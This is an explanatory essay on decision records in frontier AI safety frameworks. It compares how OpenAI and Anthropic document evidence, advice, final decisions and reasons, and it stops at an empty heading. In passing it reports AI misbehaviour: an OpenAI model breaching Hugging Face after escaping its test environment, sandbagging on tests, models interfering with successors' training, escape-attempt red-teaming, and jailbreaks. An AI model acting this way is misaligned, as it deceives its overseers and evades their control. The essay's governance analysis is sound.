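# Decision records and written reasons in frontier AI safety frameworks

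## What a decision record contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models explains how it assesses severe risks from those models and decides what to do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

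A decision record is the set of documents that together show what a company knew, what advice it had, what it decided, who made the decision, when and why. It can be a single file or several documents that fit together, such as a test report, an email with a recommendation and a signed approval. The record matters because oversight depends on somebody being able to find out later what happened. Frontier AI safety frameworks differ a good deal, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists oversight from inside and outside the company among their shared features, along with conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing.

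Some frameworks require decision records, and others name only an approver or a process. A company whose framework doesn't mention records has made no public promise to keep them, but it may still keep good ones, since a public policy rarely lists everything that staff write down.

### Thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for cyberattack. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make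 and use chemical or biological weapons.

A safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run software that watches for misuse, restrict the strongest abilities to vetted customers, and guard the models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place.

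Test results alone cannot explain a decision, because someone has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and two competent people could judge the same results differently. For example, a model at OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack might refuse requests to break into networks, with monitors that catch most of the users who try and refusals that only vetted security firms can switch off. Someone may still find a wording that gets past the refusals, and a vetted firm may have a dishonest employee. No test measures this remaining risk exactly. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

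### Three points of decision

Developers face that judgement mainly when deciding whether to train a model further, let their own staff use it, or release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research (work in a sealed-off computing environment) to employee use, and another before public release.

A decision about training can go unnoticed outside the company because no product launch or delay reveals it. In August 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, regardless of release plans.

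Anthropic points out that a model used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one of the periodic risk assessments the company has required of itself since February 2026, has a section on the review before internal deployment.

Release is the most visible of the three, but it does not always happen. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After a release, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights can trigger a new assessment.

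### From evidence to final decision

The Preparedness Framework describes one such decision step by step. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Suppose the imagined cyber model is a candidate for release. Staff run automated tests and compile the results into an input report, a written assessment for the decision-makers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews risk evidence, reads the report and may conclude that the model has crossed the High threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, such as having human experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff describe the safeguards in another input report and estimate the residual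 risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

A recommendation is advice from a person or body that does not make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes that decision by accepting or refusing the residual risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, gives the same order of reports, then advice, then the leadership's decision. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

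| Step | What happens | Documents it could leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff test the model and its safeguards | Input reports with test results and an estimate of residual risk |
| Advice | The SAG weighs the reports | A recommendation and its rationale; minutes of the discussion |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate approves or refuses | A signed and dated approval or refusal, with written reasons |
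| Board oversight | A board committee reviews; the board may reverse | Requests for information; a board resolution |
| Publication | The company informs the public | A system card or similar document |

OpenAI promises part of what the table lists. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to document the reports that go to the SAG and the SAG's decision and reasoning. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it also promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote the latter to meet Californian law and the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI does not promise in either framework that the chief executive will sign and date an approval.

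The Preparedness Framework also lets the leadership decide without the SAG. The advice step might then produce no document, and a good record would state that nobody gave advice, so that a later reader does not look for a missing memo.

### Six questions

A person who was not in the room should be able to answer six questions from a complete decision record:

1. What did the company know?
2. What did its advisers recommend?
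3. Who took the final decision?
4. When?
5. For what reasons?
6. Who disagreed?

The same questions can be used to test a framework or a law, by counting how many a later reader could answer from the documents it requires a company to write.

A record of what a company knew includes what it was unsure of. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. An entry that said only "threshold crossed" would not show whether a model had demonstrated a dangerous ability in tests or the testers could not rule one out. Anyone who later asks whether the safeguards were too weak or too strict needs to know which it was.

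The advice needs its own entry because the person making the final decision may reject it. If a company records only the outcome, nobody can tell afterwards whether the leadership followed its experts or overruled them. The record also needs to name the person who decided. "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or a delegate, so a note that "leadership approved" doesn't show which of them is responsible for the decision.

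Dates let a reader check the order of events. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and later extended a monitoring requirement to all use of Astra that involved tools. If the record gave both dates, an auditor could work out how long the model ran without the extra monitoring. The date of writing also matters, because a contemporaneous record is made at the time of the decision, before anyone knows the outcome. An account written months later may be honest, but its author knows how things turned out.

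Written reasons state why the decider made a choice, which the evidence alone does not show. OpenAI could release the imagined cyber model because it is confident in a full set of safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, it could also release the model with weaker safeguards because a rival had already released a comparable system without full safeguards. It would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The capability tests and the decision to release would be the same in both cases.

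At Anthropic, the reason for going ahead can change who must approve the Risk Report. According to Williams and Freund, if the company goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk assessment (how much its model adds to existing danger), the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

Disagreement is probably the part of a decision record that a company has least incentive to write down. One published example comes from an outside reviewer, METR, which had access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers still do not know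 whether anyone inside Anthropic said the same in July.

OpenAI's halted training run is a convenient test of all six questions. In the sentence that Help Net Security quoted, OpenAI explained that it wanted to assess the model's behaviour in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that the model acts as its developers intend. The article adds some of what OpenAI knew: the preliminary findings about Astra and an earlier incident in which an OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The quoted sentence does not identify who advised on the decision, who made it or who dissented, and it gives no date. It is informative enough for a press statement, but it would fail on most counts as a decision record.

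### Where the practice comes from

Public authorities had a duty to give reasons long before AI safety frameworks existed. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons and to refer to any recommendations or opinions required by the treaties. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency that denies a written request to briefly state its grounds, with a few exceptions. People affected by a decision can use these reasons to judge whether there is anything to challenge. Private AI developers have no general duty to give the public reasons for their decisions.

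In software engineering, the programmer Michael Nygard coined the term "architecture decision record" in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). The article describes a newcomer to a project who doesn't understand a past decision and can only accept or reverse it blindly. Nygard's remedy is a note of one or two pages with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old note and marks it "superseded". His evidence was limited to about three months' use on a few projects, where six to ten developers said they valued the context. The entry *Architecture Decision Record* on Martin Fowler's website suggests similar short records for other fields.

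Nygard's format records what the team knew and why it chose as it did, but has no section for the decision-maker's name or for dissent. Somebody who wants to hold an AI company to account would need both, though a small team that wants to understand its own code may not.

### Documents that resemble a decision record

System cards, safety cases, minutes and logs all overlap with a decision record, and people easily take one for the other.

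Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI refers readers to the cards of two earlier systems, o1 and Operator, for its tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. A reader can learn from such a card what the company knew, at least in summary. The card may also contain reasons, since OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. Williams and Freund, however, regard the reasoning behind decisions as something Anthropic's Risk Reports add to the usual content of system cards. OpenAI's list of what it will publish does not expressly include the SAG's advice, the approver's name or any objections, and the company may redact or summarise what it does publish.

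A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail used the method first, and OpenAI now lists safety cases among its new processes. Anthropic's August Risk Report uses much the same form for its argument about misalignment (models that pursue ends their developers did not intend). One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, including one based on experience with earlier models and one based on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. Readers can see what the company believed and why it rated the risk as it did. But such an argument can be complete before anyone has approved anything, so it need not include who made a decision or when.

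Minutes record a meeting. Suppose the SAG met about the imagined cyber model on 3 March, and one member wanted another month of testing, but the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group, recommended release. Good minutes would include the advice, its date and the dissent. They would not include the company's decision, because the chief executive makes it outside the meeting, perhaps days later and for reasons that nobody at the meeting heard.

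Computer logs record events automatically. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. A log entry might show that an engineer's account copied a model to public-facing servers at 14:07 on a Tuesday. The time is exact and hard to dispute, but the entry doesn't include the reason for the copy, and the engineer who carried out the instruction may have had no part in the decision.

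## Reports that set out the evidence before a decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both require staff to write up the evidence about a model's risks. OpenAI requires these reports when it is preparing to deploy a model, whereas Anthropic has published its main report on a schedule since February 2026. Readers may therefore have to wait some months to find out what Anthropic knew when it approved a particular model.

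The two companies started from nearly the same design. Anthropic introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. OpenAI introduced a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report in April 2025, and acknowledged in a footnote that they paralleled Anthropic's. Ten months later, Anthropic replaced its two reports with the Risk Report.

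### Anthropic's Capability and Safeguards Reports

Under version 2.0, Anthropic assessed its models comprehensively after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with gains from better training methods, or after six months of improvements made since the main training run. Staff wrote up the findings in a Capability Report, where they had to argue that the model was still far enough from each capability threshold. They could no longer just list test scores, because Anthropic thought tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. If staff could not make the argument, the company had to apply stronger safeguards and document them in a Safeguards Report. Both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for implementing the policy.

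Such a report can record known weaknesses in the tests along with the scores. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged on its page of policy updates that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as keeping the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing before answering (Anthropic, 2026). Tests without these techniques can make a model look weaker than it is. The internal Capability Report disclosed the gap to its readers, and Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in its policy.

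By early 2026 the central argument of the Capability Report had become hard to make. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI research threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. But the company acknowledged that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a "sabotage risk report" for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published an external version of the Opus 4.6 report the same day. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later.

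### Anthropic's Risk Report

Staff who write a Risk Report have to estimate how much risk the models pose, which is a broader task than arguing that a model is far from a threshold. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has a list of required contents. The factual part covers:

- how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess;
- the threat models, meaning the specific ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe;
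- test results and other evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour;
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are;
- anything else material to the analysis.

The report must cover at least four threat models: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key domains such as AI. For each, it analyses the residual risk and discusses whether Anthropic's models have crossed the relevant threshold. It then assesses the overall risk, explains whether the authors believe the benefits justify it, and sets out plans for monitoring and reducing it.

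Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it regards a model as posing a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger that other developers' systems already create. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its model adds little to it, the report must also cover how the model and its safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and the steps Anthropic has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation. A later reader could use this information to distinguish a claim that the model is safe from a claim that stopping would achieve little.

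Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that authors would not have to add very recent events at short notice. They may include newer information, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it is complete. If a report mentions no events from the last few weeks before publication, readers can't conclude that there were none.

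The report covers every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It covers an internal model only if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Any model that staff are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. The report would not cover an internal model whose only new danger was help with biological weapons, presumably because the public has no access to it, although someone could still steal it.

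Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an "off-cycle" analysis of an individual model when it publicly deploys one that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model already covered by a public analysis. These analyses can be part of a system card or another public document.

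At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the RSO receive the draft with this feedback. After they approve it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the draft and feedback too. At least 200 employees get the final version without redactions. All staff with regular security clearance received the unredacted version until July 2026, but they now get one with minimal redactions because Anthropic thought some material information might be too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The public gets a third version, in which Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists.

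### OpenAI's reports for a deployment

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system (one that carries out tasks with some independence) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. An incremental update can qualify if the model's abilities jump unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

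Staff first compile a Capabilities Report, which OpenAI used to call the Preparedness Scorecard. It must include the results of automated tests and any noteworthy observations that should affect how people interpret them. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. The SAG takes the score into account but is not bound by it, and also considers matters such as the reliability of the test.

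The tested model can be more dangerous than the one customers will use. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, staff choose the strongest settings, add the best available software tools, and use a version that almost never refuses a request in the tests. If a model might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging, OpenAI proposes to find a test method that overcomes this or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. A reader who mistakes the Capabilities Report for a description of the product would overestimate the danger to the public. The second report covers the effect of the safeguards.

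OpenAI lists four things that the Safeguards Report "should include". For the imagined cyber model of the previous section, they might look like this:

1. *The ways in which severe harm could occur in this deployment, each matched to safeguards.* A criminal finds a wording that gets past the refusals. An employee of a vetted security firm passes on access. The model itself attacks a system without instructions. For each route, the authors list the measures that should block it.
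2. *How well the safeguards work.* The authors might report how much effort expert testers needed to get past the refusals, what share of misuse the monitors caught, and how long staff took to fix a newly discovered weakness.
3. *The residual risk of severe harm.* The authors judge how likely a serious attack remains with all of these measures in place.
4. *Notable limitations of the information.* The testers may have had only two weeks, or nobody may have tried attacks in languages other than English.

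The fourth item is probably the most valuable to a later reader. If an attack in another language succeeded a year later, an investigator could tell whether the company had known about the gap in its testing or had overlooked it.

OpenAI does not expressly require the Safeguards Report to include the "efficacy threshold", the level of performance a safeguard has to reach. Staff choose this threshold, and a way to measure performance, when they select the safeguard. If monitors caught 95 per cent of test attacks, that would be reassuring if the threshold were 90 per cent and worrying if it were 99, so a good report would give both the result and the threshold.

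The SAG receives both reports. It can request deeper study, which may include laboratory work or tests by outside evaluators, and independent experts may add their opinions to the evidence. The group also weighs the risk that other companies' models already pose. In an emergency, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently. Other employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

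Some deployments don't produce a new report. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place, and a smaller model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. This saves work, but the evidence for a June release may be in a Safeguards Report from January. A good decision record would identify the older report and explain why it still applied.

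### The unfinished rewrite and the new safety cases

The four items above remain the best public guide to what a Safeguards Report contains, because OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded by August that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September still applied the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May does not replace these items, since the company describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

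The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a model with Critical capabilities. It had no such model in April 2025, and it would halt further development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Path to Astra*, however, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, for cybersecurity, without a new version of the framework. The post does include a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. To check the Safeguards Report for Astra, a reader would therefore need both this post and a framework written before any Critical model existed.

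The breach of Hugging Face, which contributed to the rewrite, also points to a weakness in what triggers a report. Constantin writes that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out of its test environment because, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. During development, OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework at a selected checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models justify this, so if the forecast is too low, nobody has to write the report that might correct it.

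OpenAI has since proposed requiring written evidence at an earlier point, before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. The paper's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The investigations would record what went wrong in training and how staff explained it, which isn't among the four items of the Safeguards Report.

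In September OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. It doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. By 18 November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true if the company now writes safety cases that fall short of its ideal, so a document titled "safety case" may not meet the standard of proof that the term implies in other industries.

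*Managing frontier AI risk* outlines OpenAI's safety reviews before employee use and before public release, and the two stages call for different evidence. During research, OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A review at this stage would need the results of those attempts. Once employees use a model for practical work, it has wider access, and evidence about its alignment and the controls around it becomes more important.

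At each stage, staff also need to know how "monitorable" the model is, meaning how reliably others can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If monitorability declined between two stages, finding no problems would be weaker evidence of safety at the later stage.

If every stage review produces a written record, OpenAI will have evidence from before decisions about internal use, which its deployment reports cover only in part. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Capabilities Report for every covered model goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and OpenAI promises to document the reports that the SAG receives. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so it is unclear which stage reviews reach the group and are covered by that promise.

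### Decisions taken between two reports

The table shows the difference in timing. It leaves out OpenAI's new safety cases because the company has not finished codifying them.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A deployment that could reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | Every three to six months |
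| Models covered | The model proposed for deployment | All public models on the coverage date and some internal ones |
| First recipient outside the drafting team | The SAG | Colleagues who give feedback, then the chief executive and RSO |
| New model before the next report | Needs its own reports if covered | Needs an off-cycle analysis if significantly more capable or risky |
| Scheduled review of earlier decisions | None in the framework | Internal deployments since the last report |

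Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 August with a coverage date of 15 July. On 20 August its staff start using a new model. On 10 September the company determines that this model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It would then have to publish an off-cycle analysis by 10 October. The next Risk Report would be due between 1 November and 1 February. In that report, Anthropic would have to discuss how it made the 20 August decision to let staff use the model, and whether that decision still appeared reasonable given noteworthy new information.

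In this example, the public would wait up to seven weeks for an analysis of the model and more than five months for an account of the decision. The wait for that account could reach about seven months if the decision came just after a coverage date and the next report took the full six months. The 30 days for the off-cycle analysis start when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

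Somebody at Anthropic should still have evidence in writing on 20 August. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments", which implies that an assessment exists by then. But the policy does not specify what the assessment must contain when no Risk Report is due. The document whose contents Anthropic does prescribe comes later, so it is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

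OpenAI's design is better in this respect. If the model of 20 August were a covered deployment at OpenAI, the SAG would have to receive a Capabilities Report before staff could use the model. However, nobody at OpenAI would be required to revisit the decision on a schedule. The Preparedness Framework requires a review of safeguards when the company finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, so a wrong decision that caused no visible trouble might never be reviewed. Anthropic's retrospective review could catch it. A company could sensibly require both a report before the decision and a review afterwards.

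Anthropic's duty to review past decisions also has a gap, because it covers only "in-scope" models, and an internal model is in scope only if it is in use on the coverage date. On a literal reading, if staff used a risky model in September and withdrew it in October, a report with a coverage date in November would not have to review the decision to use it. The off-cycle rule might still apply, but it would require only an analysis of the model's risks, not an explanation of how Anthropic made the decision. The policy also does not require a separate review of each decision to continue training, although Risk Reports must discuss in general how the company decides whether to continue development.

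A release that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor may not require an off-cycle analysis at Anthropic or a new Safeguards Report at OpenAI, but several such releases could add up to a large change. Anthropic's schedule limits this problem because every public model has to appear in the next Risk Report. OpenAI relies on someone noticing that the latest release has a plausible chance of crossing a threshold.

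### Two Anthropic documents compared

Anthropic has published documents of both types, so its own record allows a comparison between evidence for one deployment and evidence for a period.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. Its report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is the closest public counterpart from that period to a Safeguards Report. The report explains that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

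In the report, Anthropic also described its safeguards against misuse: classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and procedures for responding to new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It described more than 100 security controls against theft, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic had published a non-binding plan in October 2024 that already contained real-time classifiers and approval by several people for access to the weights, so anyone can compare the plan with what the company later reported.

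To understand the report fully, a reader also needs the version of the policy then in force. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It removed sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The policy had previously expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, so a claim to meet the standard covered fewer threats at the release of Opus 4 than it would have under the earlier version. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to gain unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that only a few employees might be capable of theft.

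The August 2026 Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July, and includes the misalignment argument and the section on internal deployment mentioned earlier. It contains much more than the ASL-3 report about how the company saw its overall risk that summer, but is less convenient for finding the evidence behind the approval of one model. Anthropic's policy allows a risk report to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and the report describes the evidence as of its coverage date, which may be weeks after the company approved a model.

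Anthropic revised the policy four times between its first Risk Report in February and the one in August, which makes it harder to use the reports to follow changes over time. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It also reworked the threshold for automated research. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year, which some readers took to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in the abilities of AI systems.

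The July version also made clear that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed by half without them. AI would be doing much of the work in that case, but the overall pace would not have increased. Anthropic regards the April change as a clarification and says the July wording reflects the onset of dramatic self-improvement that it wants to capture. Readers comparing the two reports' findings on automated research still need to check which wording each report used before concluding that the models, or the risk, have stayed the same.

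## Recommendations, final decisions and the duty to give reasons

After staff write up the evidence about a model, advisers recommend what to do, someone with authority decides, and someone may explain why. A company can record any of these steps without recording the others. OpenAI promises to record what its advisers recommend and why, but it does not expressly promise an internal record of why its leadership accepted or rejected the advice. Anthropic requires a written explanation of whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the two officers who approve that explanation also make the final decision. Neither company expressly requires a signed and dated decision for each model.

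Advisers' reasons are easiest to mistake for the decider's when both agree on the outcome. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) might recommend releasing the cyber model because its monitors caught 97 per cent of test attacks. The chief executive might barely look at that figure and approve the release because a rival plans to launch a similar product the following week. The record of the SAG's advice would be accurate, but it would not contain the reason for the release. If the monitors later failed, an investigator might conclude that better tests would have prevented the release, even though the chief executive would have gone ahead anyway.

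### How OpenAI's advisers reach a recommendation

The SAG is a group of leaders from different parts of the company. Its members and chair are appointed by the OpenAI leadership they advise (the chief executive or a designee). Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. A member who often gave unwelcome advice could therefore lose the seat at the end of the year. Executives usually choose their own advisers, but this arrangement makes a written record of the advice more valuable, because an outsider could use it to check whether the group ever disagreed with the people who appointed it.

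The SAG makes some decisions itself, such as approving the threat models and determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it only advises on deployment. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend better safeguards or different deployment conditions.

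These options do not include a flat recommendation against deployment. The closest is a finding that the safeguards are insufficient, but even then OpenAI describes the SAG as proposing changes that would make the deployment acceptable. OpenAI also wants the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. A member who thought no available safeguard would be enough could presumably say so, but if the record contained only the formal finding, that view might look like a request for a few improvements.

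For each deployment covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must give the leadership its recommendations, the risks and its rationale. OpenAI doesn't require this advice to be in writing, so the chair could give it orally. But OpenAI promises elsewhere to document "SAG's decision and reasoning", so even oral advice must eventually be recorded in writing.

OpenAI's promise to keep a record has no deadline, so the record may not be contemporaneous. Staff could write it a week after the release, when they already know how customers and the press have reacted. OpenAI also does not expressly require a vote count or a note of minority views. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a group split four to three could leave the same record as a unanimous one.

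"SAG's decision" is an odd phrase because the SAG mostly advises. It probably means the group's findings and recommendations. A generous reader might take it to include what the leadership did with them, but the words refer only to the SAG. OpenAI was similarly loose when it announced the framework, describing the SAG's recommendations as ranging from "approving deployment" to requests for stronger protections. The next sentence of the announcement makes clear that the leadership has the final say. Still, an employee who wrote "SAG approved" in a file would be following the company's own usage, and a later reader could easily mistake this for the final decision.

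A record that names only a team can also become hard to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI's preparedness team, which was concerned with catastrophic risks, still existed. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that it remained. If the company and a newspaper could disagree about this within weeks, an investigator some years later would want the names of the people who gave the advice.

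### The leadership's authority

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It can also decide without the SAG, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster".

There is a good argument for letting OpenAI's leadership act without the SAG's advice. Otherwise, the SAG could block a release indefinitely by never finishing its advice, although it has no veto. Waiting for the SAG could also be dangerous if a deployed model began to cause harm. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies or to cases in which the SAG is slow, and OpenAI doesn't expressly require the leadership to record that it acted without advice or to explain why.

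The public text of the Preparedness Framework also does not expressly require OpenAI's leadership to record its reasons internally when it does take advice. The leadership may keep such a record anyway, since a decision of this size usually produces emails and a company's lawyers have their own reasons to want a clear file.

OpenAI is more demanding about ordinary engineering. Among the security practices for models with High capability, it requires a formal process to ensure that changes to its systems are "properly authorized, documented, tested, and approved before deployment". It also wants several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure and comprehensive records of changes to be kept. Deploying a new model changes OpenAI's systems, so this process may well produce a dated approval. But that approval would probably come from the people responsible for the systems, who could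 give it without knowing why the chief executive had accepted the risk of a cyberattack.

The board could obtain the missing reasons through its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which can require reports and information from the leadership. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's authority over safety and security extends to all of OpenAI, including its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to the board and the committee. Members with this expertise would know what to ask for. But they do not have to ask, and if they asked only after an incident, the chief executive would be explaining the decision with hindsight.

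### What OpenAI's public reasoning adds

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" along with information about its tests. Because this promise covers the decision itself, it is the closest the Preparedness Framework comes to a commitment to publish the leadership's reasons.

OpenAI's commitment to publish has several limits. OpenAI does not define a "major" deployment, and it may redact or summarise what it publishes, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. It also promises to publish any other decisive context, but only about the model's development or capabilities, which excludes a rival's launch date. OpenAI would have to mention that date only if it counted as part of the company's "reasoning", and companies rarely disclose time pressure voluntarily.

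Customers, competitors, regulators and people who might sue the company will all read public reasons, so whoever writes them has an incentive to present the strongest argument for the release, even if the chief executive relied on a weaker one. An internal note written on the day of the decision could be blunter, and an investigator could compare it with the public reasons.

### The written justification for accepting risk

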